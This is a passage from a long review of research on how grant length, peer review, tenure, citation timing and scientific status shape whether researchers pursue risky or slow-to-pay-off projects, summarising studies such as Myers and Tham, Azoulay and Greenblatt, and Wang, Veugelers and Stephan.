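Funders hope that a longer grant will work like a late reward. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds biomedical scientists, lengthened its grants from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested the idea in a survey of 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions, in fields from medicine to the humanities. Each professor imagined receiving a grant with a randomly chosen value ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

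Across all the grants, 61 per cent of professors chose to enlarge their current projects, 53 per cent to pursue riskier ones and 36 per cent to work faster. A third chose projects less related to their current work, and 17 per cent chose to make their work more accurate or reliable. Doubling a grant's length lowered the share who chose to work faster by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on the share who chose riskier projects.

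By one of Myers and Tham's estimates, doubling a grant's length raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about three percentage points and lowered the share among other professors by nearly four. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure may face evaluations so soon that a longer grant makes no difference to them. In their sample, professors working towards tenure were on average about two and a half years from the decision, and those outside the tenure system had contracts of about that length. An eight-year grant would not postpone the tenure decision or extend the contract. Professors without tenure also have reason to be careful about renewal, since Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risky grants was larger for novice investigators.

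Longer grants therefore don't protect researchers from losing their jobs. A funder can promise money for eight years, but after three the recipient may lose the post needed to use it. The lemonade players under threat of dismissal were in much the same position, because they could collect the second-half reward only if they survived the first half. Longer grants seem most likely to encourage risk among people who already have secure jobs. For junior researchers, a funder might have to pay for the job as well as the project, or persuade universities to hold the review later.

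This conclusion is less certain than the overall results. Myers and Tham found the difference by having a computer search dozens of characteristics for any linked to different responses. A second search method also picked out tenure, but it used the same survey answers. Myers and Tham assigned grants at random but could not do the same with tenure. Tenured professors are older, have better reputations and have already passed a selection process, and any of these might explain why they responded differently. If people who win tenure were already more willing to take risks with a long grant, giving others the same security would achieve less than the survey results suggest.

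The effects were also small. Myers and Tham estimated that making grants about 30 per cent longer and 15 per cent smaller, as a real programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did, would change the share of professors choosing each of the five options by no more than about one percentage point.

In a second exercise, each professor compared a grant of two to five years with one of six to ten years, and named the amount at which the longer grant would be equally attractive. Any money unspent when a grant ended would expire. Myers and Tham summarised the answers by assuming that a grant of A dollars lasting D years is worth A^γ × D^(1−γ) to a researcher, where a higher γ means money matters more and time less. Their main estimate of γ was 0.77, which implies that a professor would give up only about 19 per cent of the money to have twice as long to spend the rest. At the average grant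 size, an extra year was worth between $34,000 and $57,000, depending on how Myers and Tham treated extreme answers.

Professors may care little about the length of one grant because they expect to win others. But Myers and Tham found that some cared much more than others when they divided the sample into fifths using traits such as age, attitude to risk and dependence on costly equipment. The fifth that valued time most would have paid about $71,000 for an extra year, compared with about $44,000 for the fifth that valued it least. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants will therefore attract different applicants, and Myers and Tham think this selection effect probably matters more than any change in how the winners work.

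Only 3.3 per cent of the professors who were emailed completed the survey, although those who did resembled the others in publications and funding. Their answers also had no consequences, since nobody had to carry out the riskier project. The survey is further limited as evidence about slow goals because its options did not include taking up a question that would need longer to answer. A professor who chose riskier projects may have been thinking of projects that were risky but quick, and one who no longer wished to hurry may have meant to spend more time on the same question.

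### Reviewers and novel proposals

A researcher with a secure job and a patient funder still has to get proposals past reviewers. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment run as part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition asked for research ideas on endocrine diseases, which affect the body's hormones, and drew 150 proposals, each by a single author. The organisers recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score out of ten, which produced 2,130 scores. Other experimenters have deliberately varied the author's fame, but here it could not affect the result because reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

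Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones did. This is a large gap, since scores typically varied by 1.7 points after adjusting for differences in reviewers' generosity and proposals' strength. The researchers think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. The pattern does not fit the suspicion that reviewers favour their own area to attract money to it.

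The most novel proposals, those that departed furthest from existing research, also received lower scores, by a similar margin. Among more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

The evidence about expertise is stronger than the evidence about novelty, because the organisers could send the same proposal to a specialist and an outsider and attribute the difference in scores to the reviewers. They couldn't make a proposal more novel without changing anything else about it. Boudreau and colleagues used statistical checks to rule out other explanations, and they suspect that reviewers misjudge ideas outside the established approach. But they acknowledge that very novel ideas may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores were correct.

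A slow project would face this penalty only if it were also very novel. Reviewers in the competition judged ideas early, before applicants had to defend a timetable, and the organisers did not vary how long the research would take.

### Disagreement among reviewers

An agency that ranks proposals by their average score ignores how much reviewers disagreed. Carson and colleagues tested whether scientists would do the same. They recruited biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants and asked them to act as the official who decides what to fund. Each participant saw four sets of four projects and ranked the projects within each set. The titles and summaries came from real grants, but the experimenters invented the scores. For each project, participants saw 30 ratings on the NIH scale, which runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), along with their average and a measure of their spread.

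The scientists preferred projects that divided the reviewers. For each increase of one in the variance of the scores, they would accept an average that was 0.1 points worse. For example, if half of the reviewers give a project a 3 and half give it a 5, the average is 4 and the variance is 1. If another project's scores are split evenly between 2 and 6, the average is also 4, but the variance is 4. The scientists would have ranked the second project higher unless its average was at least about 0.3 points worse than the first project's.

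Carson and colleagues also varied whether the projects came from the participant's own field. Participants who knew the subject best had the strongest preference for projects that divided opinion. This is surprising because specialists were the harsher judges in the medical school's competition, but the two groups had different tasks. The medical school's reviewers looked for strengths and weaknesses in a proposal, while Carson's participants saw how other people had already judged it. A specialist could mark down an idea for its flaws and still think an idea that divides the field deserves a chance.

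A separate group of scientists chose a set of projects within a budget, which the experimenters then cut or raised. Participants dropped the projects with more disagreement when the budget was cut, but added few such projects when it was raised. A temporary cut could therefore leave a funder with a more cautious set of projects even after the money returned.

Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to real and simulated review scores. The whole sample's preferences would have changed about 5 per cent of funding decisions, and the specialists' preferences about 10 per cent. In some settings with little money, the figure reached 20 per cent. These numbers measure how far scientists' preferences differ from the agency's rule, not whether the favoured projects would have produced better science. Reviewers can also disagree about a proposal because it is confusing or because it is bold.

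The participants were also spending imaginary money. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2022) paid master's students real money to choose which hypothetical research projects to fund, and set the payments to favour riskier ones. Most students still chose safer projects, and those who were generally more tolerant of risk were more willing to back a possible breakthrough. Students are not experienced scientists, and a risky project is not the same as one that divides reviewers. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that people who approve of bold research in a survey would fund as much of it when they had something to lose.

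### Trials with real grants

None of these experiments followed researchers for years. Ederer and Manso's players waited moments for each result, Myers and Tham's professors imagined up to ten years in a single sitting, and the two studies of reviewers ended once participants had made their choices. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson and colleagues write that the ideal test would randomly assign real applications to different funding rules and track the results over a long period, but that this is probably politically infeasible. They mention that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan were running a related experiment on funding rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2023.

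Cost is another obstacle. Myers and Tham report that the median grant at the institutions they studied was $300,000 over three years, or $100,000 a year. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need roughly 4,400 researchers in each of two groups to detect a shift of three percentage points in the share who take up riskier projects. That is about the size of the survey's estimate for tenured professors when a grant doubles in length. Supporting all these researchers for ten years at $100,000 a year each would cost nearly $9 billion.

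A large agency already funds thousands of researchers, so it would not have to find most of that money. The NIH alone distributes more than $30 billion a year. The agency could set the length of some grants by lottery and compare the recipients, though it would have to treat similar applicants differently and commit part of its budget far in advance. Within two or three years, it could see whether researchers with longer grants had taken up slower questions, because the equipment they buy, the students they recruit and the projects they drop reveal much about their goals. It would have to wait much longer to learn whether they had answered those questions.

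## What grant, tenure and citation records show

Funding agencies, universities and publishers have kept records for decades, so researchers can use them to study choices made with real money and jobs at stake, and to follow careers for much longer than any experiment has lasted. But nobody assigned the grants, posts or projects at random, so if bold researchers fare worse than cautious ones, the cause may be some other difference between the two groups.

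### Renewing a grant

The R01 is the NIH's standard grant for scientists who run their own laboratories. When a holder applies to renew it, a panel of scientists scores the application. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 funding periods of R01 grants held by 37,222 investigators between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed the grant after 45 per cent of these periods.

Azoulay and Greenblatt could not see the applications, so they inferred risk from the papers each grant produced. They measured extreme outcomes by the gap between the citation rankings of a grant's most-cited and least-cited papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. The last two measures use the subject keywords that indexers attach to biomedical papers. An investigator counts as pivoting if they pair keywords they had not paired in the previous five years, and as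 standing out if no other grant holder under the same panel used those pairs in a proposal that year.

The table compares the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth, adjusting for the institution, the panel, and the investigator's age, record and past funding. The tenths for disruption come from ranking all biomedical papers published in the same year.

| Measure of risk | How far the riskiest tenth's renewal rate fell below the safest tenth's | The same gap as a share of the average renewal rate | Gap between grants with similar output |
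|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 9.5 points | 20.5% | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 24.4% | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 15.2% | 9.2 points |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 9.5% | 3.0 points |

The last column compares grants that led to similar numbers of papers in similarly prestigious journals. Without this adjustment, panels that were rewarding consistently good work may appear to favor caution, because an investigator whose papers were all highly cited has a small gap between best and worst and so counts as cautious. But the adjustment can also hide part of the penalty for bold work. If bold projects yield weaker publication lists and panels refuse renewal for that reason, comparing only investigators with similar lists leaves those refusals out. Azoulay and Greenblatt report both versions. Some penalty remains on all four measures, although with the adjustment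 the most disruptive grants did no worse than ordinary ones.

In the same study, about 21 per cent of the papers that credited a grant came out more than a year after its funding ended, usually too late for the panel to consider them. An investigator whose main result is in one of those papers has to apply for renewal without it.

The records leave out new proposals that the NIH rejected. In 2015 it funded only 16 per cent of applications for new R01 grants. If the scientists with the boldest ideas were turned down or never applied, the grants in the study were less bold than the ideas scientists had. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore think they have underestimated the penalty. They also cannot distinguish investigators who were refused renewal from those who never applied for it, though they expect that most applied.

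Azoulay and Greenblatt infer risk from results, so a safe project that happens to produce one famous paper looks risky, and a gamble whose papers all attract ordinary attention looks safe. Gambles that produced no papers are missing because the study excludes grants without publications. They describe their results as associations and do not claim that risk-taking caused the refusals.

### Whether the penalty is too large

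A funder may have good reasons to give risky work lower scores. Scientists tend to be optimistic about their own projects, and some failures teach nobody anything. A public agency also has to show politicians steady results. Azoulay and Greenblatt take these reasons seriously and look for signs that the NIH is more cautious than those reasons justify.

Their first test looks at new scientists and young subjects, where a panel has little evidence to go on. On most measures, the NIH tolerated less risk in these cases than elsewhere. A sensible funder should tolerate more, because the value of the work is uncertain and one more attempt could reveal a lot. Widening the gap between a grant's best and worst papers by ten percentile points lowered the chance of renewal by about 1.2 percentage points for experienced investigators and 1.6 for those on their first R01. The penalty for standing out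 was 80 per cent larger for the newcomers, while members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed not to face it. In more novel areas of research, the penalty for pivoting was more than 50 per cent larger, but the penalty for disruption was about the same as elsewhere.

A panel might still be right to worry more about newcomers, because an established scientist who moves into an unfamiliar area has at least shown that they can finish a project, and a newcomer may not have.

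The second test uses patent citations. If panels held risky and safe work to the same standard, the risky grants they renewed should be about as useful as the safe ones. But patents cited papers from the most disruptive renewed grants about twice as often as papers from moderately disruptive ones, and grants that pivoted had an advantage of about a third. This suggests that risky grants had to be better to win renewal. The advantage for extreme outcomes disappeared when Azoulay and Greenblatt compared grants with similar output. The test also compares averages, so the risky grants that panels renewed could have been excellent even if those they narrowly refused were poor. The records are therefore better evidence that panels penalize risky work than that the penalty is too large.

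### New ideas that do well

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that grants for novel work were renewed more often and grants for risky work less often, by about the same amount. They illustrate the difference between novelty and risk with two medical discoveries. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which doctors then blamed on stress and acid. The idea was novel but quick to test, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria to show that they inflamed the stomach. Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours stimulate blood vessel growth was much harder to build on, and for more than a decade few scientists tried. Work that built on his after that delay might no longer have counted as novel.

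Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had entered the biomedical literature within the previous three years. A scientist who joins a fashionable topic two years after it opens can therefore score highly. Scientists who stand out are, by definition, working on something that other grant holders under the same panel did not propose. NIH panels may prefer new topics that other scientists have already started to work on.

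Journals also seem to favor novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined submissions to 49 journals and found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted. This suggests that reviewers don't generally dislike new ideas. In the grant competition studied by Boudreau and colleagues, however, the most novel proposals received low scores. The difference may arise because a manuscript reports what happened when someone tried an unusual combination of ideas, while a grant reviewer has to guess what will happen. The journals also never received manuscripts from novel projects that failed, or from authors who expected a rejection and sent their work elsewhere. A journal that favors novelty would help the theorist only once the proof was finished, after years of work that a university or funder had to support.

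### What bold projects earn

Scientists who take risks could still benefit overall if their successes brought enough credit. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tested this in biomedicine and chemistry. They used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network that links two chemicals if they appear in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 86 per cent of the links in new articles repeated known ones, 12 per cent connected two known chemicals for the first time, and 2 per cent involved a chemical new to the network.

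These shares barely changed, even though the ratio of possible new links to known ones rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were neglecting new possibilities. But the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of chemicals, and nobody knows how many of the pairs are worth studying. The steady shares are therefore only weak evidence of excessive caution.

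Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link but no new chemical and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. To match a conventional project's average citations, a project with a new chemical would need to be at least 65 per cent as likely to produce a paper. For example, if the conventional project had a 90 per cent chance, the bolder one would need about a 58 per cent chance. Foster and colleagues think bold projects succeed less often than this, so the extra citations do not make up for the risk.

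They could not check failure rates, because projects that produced no paper are not in the database, so their conclusion depends on a guess, though a reasonable one. They also counted citations for only three years after publication. If papers with new chemicals eventually received twice as many citations as conventional ones, a 45 per cent chance of success would be enough in the same example.

Some scientists may accept poor odds in the hope of greatness. Foster and colleagues looked at 241,176 articles that winners of 137 prizes had published in the 30 years before their awards. These articles introduced new chemicals, and new links between closely related chemicals, more often than the literature as a whole. But a list of prize winners leaves out scientists who made the same gambles and lost, so it cannot show whether the gambles were worth making. The records also do not show how long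 any of the projects took, and work on a new chemical can be quicker than work on a familiar one, which can last for decades.

### Short and long citation windows

The three-year count matters because recognition for novel papers tends to come late. The full version of Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's study, published in 2017, covers 661,643 papers from 2001. These make up more than a million entries because many papers belong to several fields. In 89 per cent of the entries, the paper cited no new combination of journals. The researchers scored the rest by how many new combinations they made and how far apart the combined journals were. They called the top 1 per cent in each field highly novel and the others moderately novel.

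The table compares the odds that papers with new combinations reached the most-cited 1 per cent of their field with the odds for comparable papers without them.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | No clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 5 | 17% higher | No clear difference |
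| 10 | 43% higher | 9% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Novel papers started slowly but did well later. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan doubt that differences in quality can explain this pattern, because lower quality doesn't fit the later success and higher quality doesn't fit the slow start.

One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a cutting blade inside an electron microscope. The microscope scanned the surface of a block of tissue, the blade shaved off a thin slice, and the microscope scanned the next layer. This made it possible to trace connections between individual neurons automatically. The paper appeared in a well-regarded biology journal, but it did not reach the most-cited 1 per cent in biology until 2012. A committee reviewing its citations three or even six years after publication would have missed much of its importance.

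Highly novel work is risky for an individual researcher, even one who can wait years for citations. If an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the most-cited group after 15 years, a comparable highly novel paper has about a 1.6 per cent chance. Highly novel papers were also more likely than ordinary ones to be among the least-cited tenth.

Most of the late success came from other fields. After 15 years, highly novel papers had 95 per cent higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields. For the first seven years, they were less likely to be among the most cited papers in their own fields, and even after 15 years they had no clear advantage there. Seven years is also the longest probation that the AAUP recommends. Academics coming up for tenure may therefore have to rely on colleagues in their own field to judge their work before other fields have recognised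 it.

Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17 per cent lower than those of comparable papers. This is compatible with Teplitskiy and colleagues' finding that individual journals prefer novel submissions, because authors choose where to submit and may send unusual work to lower-impact journals. The two studies also measured novelty differently. Lower-impact journals cannot fully explain the delay in recognition, since novel papers in leading journals also gained recognition slowly. The results held in the natural sciences and engineering, but several did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, perhaps because the database covers those fields less well.

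### After tenure

If fear of losing a job keeps academics away from uncertain work, they should do more of it once they have tenure. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015. They compared each person's publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after.

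Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and usually peaked the year before it. In laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, output then stayed near its peak, and most academics published more per year after tenure than before. In business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, output fell after the peak, and most academics published less per year after tenure than before. Very few academics in any field stopped publishing.

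The timing suggests that tenure contributed to the change. Academics who won tenure six years after their doctorates followed the same pattern as those who won it after 14, so age alone cannot explain it. Tripodi and colleagues also looked at people from similar doctoral programmes who had moved to Europe, joined government laboratories or not won tenure in the period. None of these groups showed the same sharp turn in output.

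The direction of research changed too, though less abruptly. About two-thirds of academics published on at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one, but almost everyone continued with at least one topic from before. Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty to science as a whole by looking for unusual combinations of journals in a paper's references. By this measure, a larger share of papers were novel after tenure than before, and a person's most novel paper tended to come after tenure. Papers on new topics were the most novel, but novelty also rose among papers on old ones.

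Tripodi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5 per cent by citations for its subfield and year. Both the share and the number of hits generally fell after tenure, and academics tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure. After tenure, papers on new topics were more likely to be hits than papers that continued old ones, which suggests that some academics changed topics because there was less left to discover in their old ones.

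If academics with secure jobs took more risks, one would expect their work to be more novel and include fewer hits. But they might also produce fewer hits if they worked less hard or spent more time on administration. Late recognition could also explain part of the fall in hits, because novel papers tend to gather citations slowly at first, and those from the last years of the study had little time to attract them.

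Job security therefore seems to go with somewhat bolder work, but the evidence that it causes bolder work is modest. The trend in output changed sharply at tenure, while novelty rose without an obvious break. Security might have raised novelty gradually, since new lines of research take time to reach print, but experience might also explain the rise. Tripodi and colleagues call their results correlational. They also studied only people who won tenure, so their results don't show what people denied tenure would have done with the same security. The results fit Myers and Tham's survey, in which tenured professors were the ones more likely to choose riskier projects when offered a longer grant.

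Five years is also too short to show whether tenure leads people to choose slow goals. If the theorist from the opening example won tenure in 2015 and then began a ten-year project, the records would show only a fall in publications by 2020. The fall in output among mathematicians could come from such people as well as from others who had lost interest in research, and publication counts cannot distinguish the two groups.

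### What researchers say they would do

Tenured academics still need research funding, and many say that funders limit what they can study. Fast Grants began making emergency awards for COVID-19 research in 2020. In a survey, its founders, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, asked recipients how they would use their existing funding if they could spend it without restrictions, and 78 per cent said they would change their research programme "a lot". According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the changes included more ambitious programmes, new topics and hypotheses that other scientists thought unlikely to succeed.

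The survey covered few people, and they were not typical. It asked 81 recipients about unrestricted money, so the 78 per cent represents about 63 scientists. All 81 had applied for and won money from a programme whose rules were very different from a large agency's. In *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, an article for the investment firm a16z, the founders say they made the first awards within 48 hours, asked for monthly updates of one paragraph, and let teams redirect the money to other COVID-19 research. Scientists who were content with ordinary grants had less reason to apply.

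In a 2021 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen reports that 64 per cent of recipients said their work would not have happened without a Fast Grant. But they were grateful and were answering the people who had funded them, and their work took place in an emergency in which weeks mattered.

The scientists asked about unrestricted money were also not asked about time. Those who would change their research a great deal might want to spend ten years on one problem, or to drop a long project as soon as they had a better idea. They also did not have to carry out their plans. In Tripodi and colleagues' records, academics who gained tenure took up new topics, but nearly all of them kept working on an old one. They still had to apply for grants, so they may have changed less than they wanted to. People with unrestricted money might also keep more of their old research than they expect.

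## How status affects what scientists study

Researchers with secure jobs and generous grants still depend on their colleagues' opinions. Status, the standing of a person or topic among researchers, can therefore influence the choice of research goals. A researcher's status changes how others receive their work, a topic's status draws people to it, and the fear of losing status discourages people from departing from their group's work. These effects can conflict. For example, a famous biologist may find it easy to publish on an unfashionable question, but their fame may also keep other people from working on it.

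### Recognition for those who already have it

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew which says that those who have will be given more. If he was right, a scientist who wins an award should go on to have a better career than an equally able scientist who competed for it and lost. This is hard to test, because a scientist who keeps winning may just be better.

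*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early-career grant with those who had narrowly missed it. The Dutch research council scores applications for the grant, called the Veni, which gives recent PhDs €250,000, and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants within one or two places of the cutoff have almost the same scores, so which of them win is nearly random.

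Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the Veni grant itself. Of the winners, 26 per cent later won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the losers. Winning also raised the chance of being a full professor by 2018 from 19 to 28 per cent. But the early grant did not visibly increase publications or citations, so better results probably don't explain the winners' later success.

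Only 40 per cent of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the winners, and Bol and colleagues found that departures from academia or the Netherlands did not explain the difference. These figures imply that 25 per cent of the losers who applied succeeded, compared with 44 per cent of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but succeeded at their own rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won. By this rough calculation, the difference in applications accounts for a little under a third of the gap. Winners who applied may have succeeded more often because the earlier award impressed reviewers, or because the early grant gave them time to write a better proposal.

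Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, and found a much smaller effect. Near the funding line, 20 per cent of early winners later won again, compared with 18 per cent of early losers, a difference that could be due to chance. In a statistical model of all the applicants, early winners were clearly more likely to apply again, but reviewers did not give them higher scores. The Matthew effect in grants may therefore arise more because losers stop applying than because reviewers favour past winners. This could still harm slow goals, since a young researcher pursuing one might have little to show at the first competition, lose, and then not enter the next. Neither study recorded what the applicants worked on, so this effect on slow goals is a guess.

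In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers defer to famous authors. They used a new finance paper by two members of their team. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper and varied which author's name they saw. The table covers the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named neither author.

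| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought that the conclusions had better support, although they had read the same text as everyone else.

Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation, as they would at many journals, and were more willing to review the paper when the name was Smith's. Reviewers who agreed knowing that the paper was Inoua's were less harsh than those who learned this only after agreeing, which offset part of his disadvantage. Compared with fully anonymous review, the harm to Inoua was no longer statistically significant, but the benefit to Smith was still large.

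A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and the experiment used only one paper in one field. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts that seemed to come from universities and countries of higher or lower prestige. It found only weak signs of bias. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. The advantage of status seems to vary a good deal with the setting.

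Status might matter more for a slow project than for a finished paper, because reviewers have fewer results to judge and must rely more on their opinion of the applicant. They could see three years of failed proofs as progress on a hard problem if the theorist is famous, but as a lack of ability if not. None of these experiments tested this. A famous name also helps with quick work. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 77 per cent of reviewers who saw Smith's name would have let the paper through to the next round, compared with 35 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. An author with Smith's chances gains more from writing many papers, so lenient reviewers do not by themselves make a slow goal the better choice.

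### Topics that win prizes

Topics can gain status too, and a prize is one of the few ways this happens on a known date. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman pointed out that scientists could take a prize as a sign that a topic has good prospects, or that its best work has already been done. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined which response is more common. They linked 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown similarly over the previous ten years but were not linked to a prize.

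Prizewinning topics began to outgrow matched topics the year after the prize. Ten years later, they were producing 40 per cent more papers and attracting 37 per cent more newcomers, nearly half of whom were at the start of their careers. They also attracted 47 per cent more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. These are averages, and only 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

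Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. A committee of experts may foresee which topics are about to grow, and matching topics on their past growth cannot rule this out. Some of the topics may also have had little to do with the award, since a winner can publish ten papers on a subject without winning the prize for it. Money seems a less likely explanation, because among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the number of grants stayed roughly level after the prize. Even so, the study gives direct evidence about topic choice, because it records who began to publish on a subject and who continued.

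Prizes usually come too late to help scientists through the hardest years of pursuing a slow goal, because committees award them for work that has already achieved something. They could still help when, as with Kitcher's chemists, nobody wants to be the first to switch to a neglected approach. Everyone in a field hears about a major prize at the same time, so each scientist can expect others to switch too.

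Topics grew more after a prize when the winner had taken them up recently than when the winner had studied them for a long time. Older topics may have less left to discover, which would explain the difference even if scientists are not impatient. Still, the pattern suggests that a prize for decades of patient work will draw fewer scientists to its topic than a prize for a recent success.

### When a leading scientist dies

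A leading scientist can attract people to a subject but deter those who would approach it differently. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. It identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It defined each scientist's subfields by finding articles with keywords and wording similar to those of the scientist's recent papers, and compared these subfields with those of similar scientists who had not died.

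After a star died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years, the rise had made up for the fall. Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on the subfield's central problems but drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the star's papers. The increase was greatest among papers that later became highly cited.

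Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In support, they found that outsiders entered mainly where the star had been especially accomplished. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held editorial posts, but many of these differences were not statistically significant.

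Outsiders may also have stayed away because they expected to lose the race to one exceptionally able rival and sensibly worked on something else, much as crowding deters scientists in Kitcher's model. The star's death would then open the subfield even if nobody had feared the star's disapproval. The records show who entered and when, but not which reason mattered most.

Science as a whole did not produce more papers either. The newcomers' total output did not change, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues are therefore cautious about saying whether society gained. A dominant scientist could hinder or help slow goals. They may keep outsiders from starting a long programme of their own, but they may also hold together collaborators whose long programme falls apart after the scientist's death.

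### Rank and conformity

Scientists with less status may stay close to established work because they have more to lose by leaving it. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, looked for signs of this in Japan, where professors could use block funding, which came through their university regardless of what they had published, or competitive grants, which required them to convince reviewers. Wang and colleagues asked researchers how they had paid for the work behind 1,399 papers from 2001 to 2006. Like Tripodi and colleagues, they judged a paper's novelty by the mix of journals it cited.

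One study found that papers from competitively funded projects were more novel on average than those from block-funded projects, contrary to its hypothesis that competitive grants go with more conventional work. Only higher-status researchers showed this advantage. Competitively funded papers were 0.29 standard deviations more novel than block-funded ones among associate and full professors, but 0.16 less novel among assistant professors.

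Assistant professors on block funding wrote more novel papers than their senior colleagues, so they did not lack new ideas. They had traditionally been safer from dismissal than American professors without tenure, although reforms were beginning to change this. But they still had to compete for promotion, so job security may not be enough to free researchers to pursue new ideas when their advancement depends on what their seniors think of them.

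Men and women differed in much the same way as senior and junior researchers, but women led only 5 per cent of the projects, and the difference was not significant under other definitions of competitive funding. Researchers outside Japan's seven most prestigious universities showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Reviewers may have rejected unusual proposals from junior researchers, or junior researchers may have become more cautious. To distinguish between these explanations, Wang and colleagues compared projects that went to plan with projects that changed along the way. The disadvantage for junior researchers was larger in projects that changed, which suggests that some became more conventional after winning the money. Wang and colleagues admit that this test relies on strong assumptions. The scientists they studied also chose which money to use for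 each project, so the funding may not have caused the difference. Since the study measured the novelty of finished papers, it cannot show whether anyone gave up a slow question.

Many sociologists expect people in the middle of a status order to conform the most, a hypothesis called middle-status conformity. The reasoning is that people at the top can break with custom because nobody doubts that they belong, while people at the bottom have little standing to lose and may not expect acceptance however they behave. Those in the middle have a position to protect and some hope of improving it, so they are the least likely to break with custom. Sociologists have found this pattern among Silicon Valley law firms and in the market for investment advice. *Squeezed in the Middle*, a psychological study, describes people of middle status as trading creativity for focus.

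The hypothesis has little direct support in science. Testing it would require comparing what scientists at three or more levels of status chose to study, but Wang and colleagues compared only higher and lower status. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for standing out was largest for investigators with a first major grant and smallest for the most eminent, which suggests that the pressure to conform eases as status rises rather than peaking in the middle. But their records show how panels treated unusual work, not how many scientists avoided it.

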